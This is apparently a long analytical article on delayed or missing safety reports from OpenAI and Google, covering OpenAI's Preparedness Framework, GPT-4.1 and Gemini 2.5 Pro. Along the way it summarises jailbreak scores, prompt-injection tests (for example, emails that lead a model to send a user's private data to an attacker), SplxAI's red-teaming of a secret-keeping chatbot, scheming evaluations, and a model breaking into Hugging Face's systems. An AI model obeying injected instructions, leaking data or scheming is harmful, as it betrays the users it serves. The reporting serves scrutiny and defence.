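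Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". "Quietly" seems fair, given the list of key changes OpenAI appended to version 2. In the relevant entry, OpenAI says only that the new version gives more detail on drawing out a model's abilities and that it will consider "a range of techniques". The list also omits that OpenAI weakened its promise on outside audits and dropped a rule that it would retest whenever a model's effective computing power more than doubled.

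Adler said he was "overall happy" to see the update. In a fuller statement quoted in CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, he accepted that people could disagree about whether tests on fine-tuned models were necessary. He thought it better for OpenAI to drop a promise than to leave it in place without following it, but he wanted the company to be open about having dropped it.

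Stein-Perlman believes OpenAI had ignored its promises on fine-tuning and audits. That is slightly too harsh on fine-tuning, since the company had reported a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o. He is probably right that the rewrite changed OpenAI's testing less than its text suggests. However, the rewrite did remove a written promise that outsiders could hold the company to.

When CyberScoop asked OpenAI to clarify its policies, a spokesperson pointed to the passage that defines which releases the framework covers, and to a 2023 statement about focusing on models beyond the industry frontier. This helps explain why some models get no full evaluation, but it does not address Adler's complaint, which was about the models that are fully evaluated.

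### Automated tests and which releases need them

Version 2 divides testing into two stages. Every model the framework covers goes through "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests with warning scores that OpenAI sets in advance. "Deep dives" include red-teaming by human experts, laboratory studies and work by outside evaluators. If a model stays below the warning scores, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend taking no further action, so OpenAI could release a frontier model without a deep dive on it. OpenAI does promise periodic deep dives to check that the automated tests measure the right things.

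OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that its tests had to keep up. This matches its answer to the Financial Times about automation. Mowshowitz accepted that automated tests were inevitable but thought it very unwise to rely on them alone for a model near a threshold, such as o3, which was near the one for biology.

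Stein-Perlman suggested a different remedy for rushed testing. He argued that a company unwilling to delay a launch should assume its models are somewhat more capable than the tests indicate and act on that higher estimate, rather than try to fit in every test before release. OpenAI acknowledges that its results are a lower bound, but it does not specify in version 2 how large a margin it adds.

A release needs this evaluation if it has "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" that existing safeguards do not already address. OpenAI gives these examples:

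- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company;
- any agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff use it;
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as releasing its weights;
- a minor update or a smaller derived model, if its abilities have increased unexpectedly.

Stein-Perlman considered this scope wide and welcomed it, particularly because it includes agents that OpenAI uses internally. The weak point is that OpenAI doesn't define "frontier model" and leaves unclear cases to its own advisory group. Only the day before, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

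### The clause on rivals

Under the heading "Marginal risk", OpenAI considers what it should do if another developer produces a model with High or Critical capability and protects it less well. Such a model would make the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI did, and OpenAI's own safeguards would then prevent less harm. Strict controls on one model that can help build a biological weapon achieve little if anyone can download another that is just as good. In that case OpenAI "could adjust" the safeguards it requires for that type of risk, but only if it:

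- rigorously confirms that the rival has done this;
- judges that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

The clause does not allow OpenAI to copy a rival's safeguards exactly, or to relax its rules on cyberattacks because a rival was careless about biology. It also does not cover testing time, fine-tuning or system cards. It could not have justified weaker safeguards on o3, because the safeguards it covers become compulsory only at "High", a level o3 had not reached.

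Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Their account leaves out the conditions on such a release and confuses a model's abilities with the risk that remains after safeguards. OpenAI can release a model with Critical abilities without using the clause about rivals if it thinks the safeguards are sufficient.

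The longtime OpenAI critic Gary Marcus told Goldman and Kahn that the clause foreshadowed a race to the bottom and that competitive pressure really governed the company's decisions. Stein-Perlman thought the clause was good. He didn't trust OpenAI to stay safer than its rivals, but he preferred a company that had promised to admit publicly when it was lowering its standards to one that might lower them silently. Mowshowitz partly agreed, and wanted OpenAI to have to name the rival. He also pointed out that two companies could each claim the other was reckless, and suggested that a trusted third party should decide. OpenAI currently judges for itself whether it has met its own conditions.

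In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) sorted the framework's provisions by how strongly each one binds the people it addresses. They concluded that the framework asks for safety measures but never requires them, since the chief executive can overrule the advisory group. The clause on rivals was new in 2025, but the chief executive already had this power under the 2023 version, and in both versions the board can reverse his decision.

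Another new passage attracted less attention but may matter more in practice. When the advisory group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rivals' models that have crossed the same thresholds and the safeguards on them. This is part of the ordinary procedure, and the clause's conditions, including the public acknowledgement, do not apply to it. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore influence a release without OpenAI invoking the clause.

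Together these passages show that by April 2025 OpenAI was planning for what its rivals might do, which it had not done in the 2023 framework. OpenAI names no rival and refers only to "a growing number of labs producing frontier AI models". It may have meant DeepSeek, since anyone can download R1, but other companies would fit too. Mowshowitz listed Meta, xAI and DeepSeek as companies that might behave recklessly. The document is weak evidence that competition caused the shorter tests. OpenAI gives a technical reason for automating the tests, although how often it releases a model is a commercial choice that rivals can influence.

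### The clause since April 2025

As of late 2026, OpenAI was not known to have used the clause. It must announce any adjustment, so using the clause in secret would have broken its own rules.

The most obvious occasion for using the April 2025 change came in August 2026, when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, the first time OpenAI had given it to any model. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections, and it justified the planned release by those protections, not by what rivals had done. For example, when OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with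 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

By then OpenAI had decided to change the framework again. On 18 August, after another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was rewriting it. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), does not mention the clause on rivals. In version 2, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. When it rated Astra Critical two weeks later, it still linked to the April 2025 version.

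## OpenAI's Deep Research and GPT-4.1

Between February and April 2025, OpenAI launched two products without system cards. It published the card for Deep Research 23 days after launch and never published one for GPT-4.1. The Deep Research delay is fairly easy to defend, because OpenAI first released the tool to a limited group and published the card when it had promised to. Its argument that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" was weaker, because it had said the same of GPT-4.5 in February and still published a card for that model.

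### Three weeks without a card for Deep Research

Deep Research takes 5 to 30 minutes to search the web and write a report with citations. It ran on an early version of o3 that OpenAI had adapted for browsing, so paying customers were using a form of o3 ten weeks before OpenAI released o3 itself.

OpenAI launched Deep Research on 2 February 2025 for subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month. The launch post, *Introducing deep research* (2025), rated the risk as "Medium" and promised a system card "when we widen access to Plus users". OpenAI published the card on 25 February. Simon Willison noted in *Deep research System Card* (2025) that subscribers to the $20 Plus plan got access the same day, with ten queries a month.

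Some users objected to the wait. A petition, *Demand for Immediate Release of OpenAI's Deep Research System Card*, complained that Pro users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area already had the tool, and asked whether OpenAI assumed they posed no risk.

OpenAI described the Pro launch as a "limited release" that it would keep testing and monitoring. It later said it had used the time before the wider release for more human probing and automated tests of certain risks. A high price limits the number of users, which helps with harms that grow with that number, such as people looking up a stranger's home address. It does much less to stop a single determined attacker, who can pay the $200.

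The extra testing also does not fully excuse withholding the card. OpenAI says it had already run its dangerous-capability tests before the Pro launch, so it could have published those results on 2 February and updated them later.

### What the Deep Research card disclosed

The launch post gave the rating as "Medium" but omitted much of the detail. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) rated the model Medium in all four categories the company then tracked: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. Medium was the highest level at which OpenAI's rules at the time allowed a release, and the company had never before rated a model Medium for cybersecurity.

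Most of the cybersecurity evidence came from capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text. With 12 attempts at each challenge and no web access, Deep Research solved 82% of the high-school challenges, 55% of the college ones and 47% of the professional ones. Its college score was nearly three times o1's. Web access raised the scores to 92%, 91% and 70%, but OpenAI found that the model had often found hints or published solutions online. Once OpenAI excluded those attempts, browsing made no significant difference. OpenAI concluded that the model posed no significant risk to the general public, partly because real attacks are longer and messier than these exercises.

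The card already warned that OpenAI's models were close to the "High" threshold in biology, a warning OpenAI would repeat for o3. The company expected them to cross it "in the near future". Biosecurity experts tested whether a version without the final safety training could help design new threats. They found it clearly better than o1 at connecting ideas from different sources, but none of the 31 scenarios they analysed reached the "high" or "critical" level, and the model never produced an idea that was both new and feasible.

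Other findings concerned the risks of browsing. One outside tester used the tool to find the social media accounts and communication channels of a group known for promoting violence. OpenAI also tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions on a web page for the model to obey. Before OpenAI added protections, the most successful text attack worked about 4% of the time and the most successful image attack 18.5%. Afterwards, no text attack worked more than 0.5% of the time and no image attack more than 2.6%, although OpenAI tried each image attack fewer than 40 times.

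An outsider could not have guessed much of this from a one-word rating, though none of it shows that OpenAI should have held back the launch. OpenAI wrote that informing the world about the model's new hacking abilities, "including through this card", was a "necessary part" of preparing for more dangerous models. By that standard the card was three weeks late, though the White House commitments set no deadline and OpenAI had been open about its timetable.

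### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April, along with two smaller versions called mini and nano. At first, all three were available only through OpenAI's API, which lets developers build the models into their own products. OpenAI published no system card and did not plan one. SplxAI's *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025) reports that this was because OpenAI did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model.

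The benchmark results in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* mostly support the description of GPT-4.1 as "not a frontier model". GPT-4.1 got 48% on a mathematics competition on which o1 got 74% and o3-mini 87%, and it was also behind both on graduate-level science questions. It beat both at coding, solving 54.6% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 49.3% for o3-mini and 41% for o1. OpenAI advertised it as "a leading model for coding", but the model behind Deep Research had already scored 68% on that benchmark in February, with a different scaffold.

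Whether OpenAI owed the public a report on GPT-4.1 depends on which frontier the White House commitments mean. The model was outside their scope if they mean the frontier at the time of its release, but almost certainly within it if they mean the frontier of July 2023. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 outperformed GPT-4o, which came out after that date, "across the board".

OpenAI evidently preferred the narrower reading. Its spokesperson pointed CyberScoop to a 2023 statement that repeats the commitments' phrase, "more powerful than the current industry frontier". The spokesperson also cited the new Preparedness Framework, which is an odd defence because OpenAI published it the day after releasing GPT-4.1.

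The narrower reading is defensible, but it doesn't match how OpenAI had behaved until then. OpenAI had published a system card for the small model o3-mini in January. The *o1 System Card* had covered o1-mini, and the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, published two days after GPT-4.1 came out, covered o4-mini. These precedents are weaker than they look, because a small reasoning model can be very capable. On the mathematics competition, for instance, o3-mini did better than the full-size o1.

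GPT-4.5 is the better comparison, because OpenAI gave it a system card with dangerous-capability results despite the same disclaimer. When OpenAI told developers that it would switch GPT-4.5 off in the API on 14 July, it was moving them from a model with a safety report to one without. It explained that GPT-4.1 offered "improved or similar performance on many key capabilities" at a much lower cost. That explanation weakens one possible defence, that GPT-4.5 needed a card because it was a very large model and OpenAI could not be sure what it could do until it had tested it.

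OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke gave a longer defence on 14 May. He argued that GPT-4.1 introduced no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as sound) and was not more intelligent than o3. Both points seem correct, though GPT-4.1 could take in about eight times as much text at once as GPT-4o. The public also could not have compared GPT-4.1 with o3 on launch day, because OpenAI released o3 two days later.

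Heidecke's argument works well for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" in every category. A model that is less capable across the board is unlikely to reach that level either, and a second full round of tests would probably have taught OpenAI little. (GPT-4.1's strength in coding is a small reason for doubt.)

But a system card also contains tests of how readily a model refuses harmful requests and how easily users can get around its refusals. A less intelligent model may well do worse on these tests. Customers who build products on a model need this information whether or not the model is at the frontier. Dominik Jurinčić, a data scientist at SplxAI, which tests AI products for security flaws, told CyberScoop that he thought OpenAI's policy was consistent but made little sense for a model that the company was advertising as a kind of successor to GPT-4o and that many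 businesses would adopt.

### The Safety Evaluations Hub

On the day of Heidecke's defence, OpenAI began adding GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat (2025), paying subscribers got it first, while GPT-4.1 mini replaced GPT-4o mini for all users, including those on the free plan. Michelle Pokrass, who led part of OpenAI's training work, said the company had planned to keep GPT-4.1 in the API but that users had asked for it. The models now had a much larger audience than in April, whatever OpenAI had assumed then about who would use them.

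That day, OpenAI also opened its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a web page with safety scores for many of its models. These were the first such scores for GPT-4.1, which had been released a month earlier. The ranges in the table come from eWEEK's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub* (2025), and a higher score is better in every row.

| Test | GPT-4.1 | Range across OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
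| Published jailbreak techniques (StrongReject) | 0.23 | 0.23–0.85 |
| Jailbreaks written by human testers | 0.96 | 0.90–1.00 |
| Obeying the system's instructions over a user's | 0.71 | 0.50–0.85 |
| Correct answers to short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.40 | 0.09–0.59 |
| Correct answers about people (PersonQA) | 0.63 | 0.17–0.70 |

GPT-4.1 also scored 0.99 on ordinary harmful requests, as most of the models did, and 0.86 on a harder set.

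A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into answering a request it would normally refuse. GPT-4.1 had the lowest score on the hub for StrongReject, an academic collection of common jailbreak techniques. For each forbidden request, OpenAI counted only the most effective tenth of the techniques, and GPT-4.1 stayed safe against those 23% of the time, which does not mean that 77% of all jailbreaks worked. Averaging over every technique gives much higher scores. OpenAI had used that easier measure in the Deep Research card, where GPT-4o scored 0.89 and Deep Research 0.93. It explained in the card that the harder measure is more sensitive to mistakes by the automatic grader.

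VentureBeat gave more weight to the 0.96 on jailbreaks from human testers, which it took as a sign of better safety in typical use. That may be right, but every model on the hub scored at least 0.90 on that test, so it does little to distinguish robust models from weak ones. Someone who wants to misuse a model will choose whichever technique works, and anyone can copy the StrongReject techniques from the published literature. The low StrongReject score therefore seems more informative about deliberate misuse.

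This is also the clearest example of what a system card would have shown. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* had reported results on both sets of jailbreaks, using the same strict measure for StrongReject. A similar card for GPT-4.1 would have given developers the model's score on 14 April, before they built products on it. OpenAI says it uses the hub's tests when deciding whether to release models, so it presumably had the results by then.

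OpenAI promised to update the hub periodically, whereas a system card describes a model at launch. The hub also lets readers compare several models on the same page. But OpenAI called its contents a "subset" and a "snapshot". They covered only text, although GPT-4.1 can also interpret images, and only four subjects: forbidden content, jailbreaks, factual errors and conflicting instructions. OpenAI did not include dangerous-capability tests or findings from outside testers.

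OpenAI referred readers to its system cards for a fuller picture, but it had not published one for GPT-4.1. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* (2025) also pointed out that OpenAI both ran the tests and chose which results to share, so outsiders could not be sure that it was disclosing every problem. The same is true of most of a system card, though cards often include some work by outsiders.

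### What outsiders found after the release

SplxAI published a comparison of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on 22 April, eight days after GPT-4.1's release. It set up a chatbot as an imaginary financial adviser, with long instructions to discuss only the company's services, keep the instructions secret and protect an administrator's password that SplxAI had planted in them. It then ran more than 1,000 simulated attacks in 11 categories, including phishing, data theft and attempts to draw the chatbot off topic.

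When SplxAI gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 the same instructions, GPT-4.1 failed more often. SplxAI describes the difference inconsistently, as "more than 2x" in its report's summary and threefold in the body. The difference was clearest when users asked for things outside the chatbot's job. GPT-4o completed about 9% of these requests, and GPT-4.1 completed nearly 30%.

That sounds worse than it was, because SplxAI's examples include trivia questions and unit conversions, which are harmless even if a company may not want to pay for them. SplxAI also sells this kind of security testing, so it had a commercial interest in finding problems.

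SplxAI's explanation is still plausible. OpenAI had trained GPT-4.1 to follow instructions more literally, whereas GPT-4o was better at inferring what a company would not want. A developer can easily write down what a chatbot should do, but, as Jurinčić told CyberScoop, "explaining 'everything else' explicitly is very hard".

Small edits based on OpenAI's advice made GPT-4.1's results worse, but a complete rewrite of the instructions led it to reject most of the attacks. CyberScoop reports that the rewrite took SplxAI's team four to five hours, and a company without security specialists might never attempt it. SplxAI complained that OpenAI's announcement had not told developers to change their instructions. That is a little unfair, because OpenAI said in its launch post that GPT-4.1 could be more literal and recommended "being explicit and specific in prompts". However, OpenAI did not warn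 that safety instructions written for GPT-4o might stop working.

A system card would probably have shown only part of this. The closest of OpenAI's usual tests measures how a model handles conflicts between the system's instructions and a user's, and GPT-4.1's score of 0.71 on it was unremarkable. That score might have prompted a careful developer to check, but it would not have shown how a particular chatbot behaved after the switch from GPT-4o. Businesses would still have needed to run tests like SplxAI's on their own products.

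A second group of researchers, led by Owain Evans, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on code with security flaws and then examined its answers on other subjects. According to *Tests Suggest OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Is Less Aligned Than GPT-4o*, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gave "misaligned responses" more often than GPT-4o did after the same kind of training, including on questions about gender roles.

The result is worrying because the training data contained nothing about gender roles, and a business could in principle accidentally cause the same effect by fine-tuning a model on its own poor code. The result does not show that GPT-4.1 behaves this way as OpenAI released it.

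This result would very likely not have appeared in a system card. OpenAI's cards that spring mainly covered the models it was releasing and versions it had altered to measure dangerous abilities, and they were not designed to find unexpected side effects of a customer's fine-tuning. Evans and colleagues found the effect because they were already studying that question, and they could do so only once GPT-4.1 was available to them. This supports letting outsiders work on a model, before or after release, but it has little bearing on the missing card.

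Later evidence agreed with the low StrongReject score. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the findings. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that reasoning models such as o3, o4-mini and Claude 4 resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models like GPT-4.1 were susceptible to misuse. If a model's risk depended only on its intelligence, as a simple reading of Heidecke's defence might suggest, one would expect roughly the opposite.

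OpenAI could have published a shorter card for GPT-4.1 without running a full frontier evaluation. It could have reported the refusal and jailbreak results and relied on the tests of o3 for the dangerous capabilities. It has since published a separate card for a general chat model, the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which includes tests of jailbreaks, prompt injection and answers to users in mental distress.

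## Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the report that came three weeks later

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It promoted the model as its most capable yet, so it could hardly argue, as OpenAI could about GPT-4.1, that this was not a frontier model. Google published a short report 22 days after the release and added the dangerous-capability results on 28 April, almost five weeks after the release. It argued that the model was an "experimental" preview and that a report was due only with the finished product. That defence is weak, because Google had given the model to all its free users within days. Critics also suspected that Google had not finished its safety tests, and the evidence on that is mixed.

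The benchmark results in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) show why Google could not use the "not a frontier model" argument. On graduate-level science questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the listed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek when each had a single attempt. It also had the highest listed score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, though the card gave no score for xAI's Grok 3. It scored below Claude 3.7 Sonnet at fixing real software problems (63.8% to 70.3%) and below GPT-4.5 at recalling facts. A model with these scores was probably within the scope of the White House commitments on either reading of "frontier".

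### From the release to the technical report

- **25 March:** Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro with the label "experimental", and opens it to all free users within days.
- **2 April:** A spokesperson tells Fortune that a report is "forthcoming".
- **3 April:** Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, tells TechCrunch that the model card will come with the production launch.
- **16 April:** Google publishes the first model card.
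- **28 April:** Google adds dangerous-capability results to the card.
- **6 May:** Google releases an updated preview version, and revises the card three days later to cover it.
- **17 June:** Google declares the model generally available and publishes a long technical report.

Press accounts disagree about the last step. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, put the longer report in "late June, months after the full version was released". But the cover of Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report, has the date 17 June, and Google wrote that it had evaluated the model "up to version 06-17". The report therefore came out with the finished version. It was months late only if one counts from the March preview, which is how the critics counted. (Journalists also disagree about the length of the April card, which they gave as six or eight pages.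 It has seven numbered pages and a cover.)

### What each document disclosed

Until Google published the first model card on 16 April, the public had only the company's assurance that it had tested the model, and could not know what most of the tests covered or found. The card described the kinds of test Google ran, but Google did not disclose until 28 April whether the model was any better than its predecessors at helping someone build a weapon or break into a network. Google did not publish outside testers' findings until the technical report, and did not publicly name any of those testers until August.

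| | Card of 16 April | Card as updated on 9 May | Technical report (June, revised in July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability results | None | Full results for the March version, and some cyber results for the May version | Results that extend to the June version |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | One item in a list of tests | A long section with thresholds and results | A similar section with newer results |
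| Outside testers | No mention | A mention, without names or findings | A section on methods and findings, without names |
| Rates of unsafe answers | Only changes from an older model | Only changes from an older model | Some actual rates |
| Attacks through hidden instructions | None | None | Success rates for three kinds of attack |

Most of the April card describes training data, hardware and benchmarks. The safety section fills about two pages and lists the kinds of test used, including evaluations under the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's rules on dangerous abilities. Google gave no results from those evaluations but promised a report on them "soon".

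The card did contain five automated scores, each given as a change from the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, the new model broke Google's content rules 3.6 percentage points less often when answering text prompts. The card did not give the older model's rate, so a reader could not tell whether the new one broke the rules in 1% of cases or in 30%. The AI Agent Index's *Gemini* entry, part of a catalogue hosted by MIT, also notes that Google did not report absolute numbers for these tests.

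The April scores also depended heavily on how Google had built its tests. When Google improved the tests and scored the same March model again for the May card, the reduction in text violations grew from 3.6 points to 7.0, while the gain in following instructions safely shrank from 12.6 points to 4.3. Google reasonably warned readers not to compare the two sets of scores.

The technical report is more useful. In its July edition, Google reported that automated attackers got Gemini 2.5 Pro to break the rules on dangerous content 24.3% of the time, compared with 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google also published results on prompt injection, the hidden-instruction attack that OpenAI had covered in its Deep Research card. In Google's test, an attacker sends the user an email containing instructions for the model. The user asks Gemini to summarise the email, and the attack succeeds if Gemini sends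 the user's private information to the attacker.

Google used three automated methods to write the malicious emails and tested the best email from each on 500 simulated conversations. The success rates against Gemini 2.5 Pro were 61.4%, 63.8% and 30.8%. All three were at least 35 percentage points lower than for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a real improvement. But a developer who built an email assistant on the preview in April would surely have wanted to know that two of the attacks still worked more than half the time.

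### The alert for cyberattacks

The most important omission from the first card concerned hacking. Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. It also sets an alert threshold well below each level. If a model stays under an alert threshold, Google expects models built before the next regular round of tests to stay under the critical level. Google can therefore rely partly on a predecessor's results when it assesses a new model.

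In the updated card, Google reported that the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached no critical level but had crossed one alert threshold, for help with high-impact cyberattacks. A model reaches the critical level in this area if it cuts the cost or resources needed for such attacks by a factor of ten or more. Google tested for this with challenges based on skills real attackers need, such as finding information about a target and staying hidden. The March version solved 6 of the 8 easy challenges, 11 of the 28 medium ones and 4 of the 12 hard ones, which are at the level of an experienced security professional.

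Google thought a revision "in the next few months" might reach the critical level. It said it would test more often and had sped up its work on protections. By June, the model's scores had risen to 7 easy, 14 medium and 6 hard challenges, but it still had not reached the critical level. Google counted a challenge as solved if any of 30 to 50 attempts succeeded, so the scores reflect what a persistent user might get from the model rather than what it does reliably.

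Google designed its alert thresholds to give early warning, so crossing one does not show that the release was a mistake. But companies and governments with networks to defend had good reason to want this result in March, when the model became available to anyone who might attack them.

### Whether Google had finished its tests

The delay made some people wonder whether the results existed. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the April card "meager". He thought it suggested that Google had not finished its safety testing before the release, and perhaps still hadn't. He said Google might instead have finished the testing and adopted a policy of withholding the results until all its users had the model. If TIME is right that every free user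 already had access by early April, that policy would not explain the delay.

In the April card, Google listed the Frontier Safety Framework evaluations among the tests it had "held prior to release", and Doshi said that Google had already run its safety tests. These statements seem to directly contradict Bankston's first suspicion, but they do not settle the matter.

Other statements are more compatible with the possibility that Google had not completed tests for dangerous capabilities before release. The spokesperson who spoke to Nolan and Kahn on 2 April named two kinds of pre-release test: development evaluations, which take place during and after training, and assurance evaluations, which a separate team runs to inform the release decision. Neither is a test for dangerous capabilities, although the spokesperson may not have meant the list to be complete. When Google updated the card,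 it removed the words "prior to release" from the sentence about its tests. It also explained that its evaluations of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level.

Bankston's suspicion is possible but unproven. Google would not have needed the older results if it had the full set for Gemini 2.5 by 25 March, but it may only have been explaining how its framework works. Neither version of the card gives dates for the tests.

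If Google did release the model based on the Gemini 2.0 results, that was consistent with its framework. The framework assumes that dangerous abilities grow gradually enough that if one model stays below the alert threshold, the next will stay below the critical level. The assumption held in this case, since Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed an alert threshold but did not reach the critical level. Google still described the assumption slightly more carefully afterward. In the May card it wrote that it "can assume" later models will not reach a critical level if the current one triggers no alert, but in June it wrote only that they were "unlikely" to reach one.

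Google clearly used this reasoning for the 6 May version, repeating some of the cyber tests and relying on the March results for the other dangerous capabilities. Kilpatrick (2025) announced in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* that Google was releasing this version "a couple of weeks early" so that developers could have it sooner. The light retesting is easier to accept than the lack of a report in March, because Google disclosed within three days which tests it had repeated and which it had not.

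### What the outside testers did

In the technical report, Google described testing by several outside groups, some of them companies and some from civil society, which it had paid for their time. They had black-box access for "a number of weeks" through AI Studio, Google's website for developers. They could turn down or switch off the safety filters only as far as AI Studio already allowed. The groups designed their own tests and wrote their own reports, and Google's experts then rated the severity of their findings.

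The results were mostly reassuring. One group tested whether the model would deceive users or sabotage other AI models, and found it about as able to scheme as other models the group had evaluated. The group did not think it capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way. Another group had experts in biology, chemistry and logistics play attackers planning a mission. The model gave them detailed and often accurate information, but its steps were too general to enable an attack. Its answers on radiological and nuclear subjects were also accurate but lacked enough technical detail to act on.

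Another set of tests covered radicalisation and harm to democracy. Google described the method and said it had passed the findings to the relevant teams, but it did not publish them. Readers needed the findings most in this area, since Google acknowledged having no equivalent tests of its own.

All these groups tested the preview version of 6 May, almost certainly after the model's first public release on 25 March, and Google stated that they did not test the final version. The published findings therefore cover neither the first public version nor the final one. They are still relevant to both because the versions were closely related, but the later cyber scores show that the model's abilities were changing. Google arranged no outside safety testing for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheaper model in the same family, because it reserves such testing for its most capable models.

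### The argument that a preview needs no report

Doshi gave Google's main justification for the delay in an interview with TechCrunch. According to TIME's summary of the interview, Google uses experimental releases to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it. It then publishes a model card covering the tests it has already done when the model goes into production.

There is a practical case for releasing a trial version before its full report. Google replaced the March version in May and updated the model again in June, so a full report on the March version would soon have described a model that few people used. A company that has to write a long report for every trial version might also run fewer trials, and trials with real users can find problems that testers miss.

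But this was a wide release. Days before Doshi's interview, Google had rolled the model out to hundreds of millions of free users and written on X that it wanted the model in "more people's hands asap". If Google had already run the tests, as Doshi said, it could have published a summary of the results with little effort and replaced it later. OpenAI had published a full card for GPT-4.5, which was also a preview.

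Google soon departed from Doshi's rule by publishing the April card while the model was still a preview. By then it had changed the label from "experimental" to "preview", but the model was the same one from March, according to a footnote in Google's May card.

Whether Google kept its Seoul commitments depends largely on when it "deployed" the model, because signatories promised to assess risks before deployment. If deployment began with general availability on 17 June, Google had already published a model card and given the model to outside testers, and it released the full report that day. If deployment began on 25 March, all of this was late. The March date is the much more natural reading, because the safety tests are meant to address the danger of misuse, and the experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was as easy to misuse as the finished one.

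Neither the Seoul text nor the White House commitments set a firm deadline for the report. A Google spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion the company had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". Google's denial is defensible if the promises are read literally, but it does not explain why the public had to wait for results that Google says it had.

Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would bring a car or a plane to market and look into its safety afterwards. Google said it had tested its model, so the comparison fits better as a point about who does the checking. Outside regulators check cars and planes before the public uses them, but the public had to take Google's word that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

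Bankston also objected to Google's plan to publish a fuller safety report only "once per model family". He pointed out that a version fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original model, and under this plan Google might never publish separate results for it.

### The British lawmakers' letter

The dispute returned on 29 August, when 60 British lawmakers from several parties signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the chief executive of Google DeepMind. PauseAI UK is an activist group, and the number of signatories has since grown to 63. They include Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, a campaigner on digital rights. The signatories accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" and relied mainly on the Seoul promise to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks. They asked Google to do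 three things:

- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it;
- publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models;
- state for each release which governments and other outsiders tested the model, and when.

Their account of what Google had published was incomplete. They complained that a "minimal" card had appeared a month after the release, but it had taken 22 days. They did not mention the dangerous-capability results of 28 April or the technical report, which had been public for ten weeks by then. Their complaint about the testers' identities was justified. Google had not answered when Nolan and Kahn asked in April whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, and it had named no outside tester in the card or the technical report.

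Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. In the statement that Nolan quotes, it said that checks by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers were part of how it developed its models, including Gemini 2.5. It told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis were also among the outside testers, and that the UK institute had received the model only after its release on 25 March.

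Without that last detail, a reader of the statement would probably assume that the institute had tested the model before its public release. The Seoul commitments do not require a government to test a model before release, so the late access was not in itself a clear breach. But the signatories had asked for this kind of information, and Google took five months to provide it. Google almost certainly knew whom to ask, because it had given the institute earlier generations of Gemini to evaluate.

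Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group was also concerned about other apparent violations, and had focused on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The letter is therefore not evidence that Google behaved worse than its competitors.

### Later Gemini models

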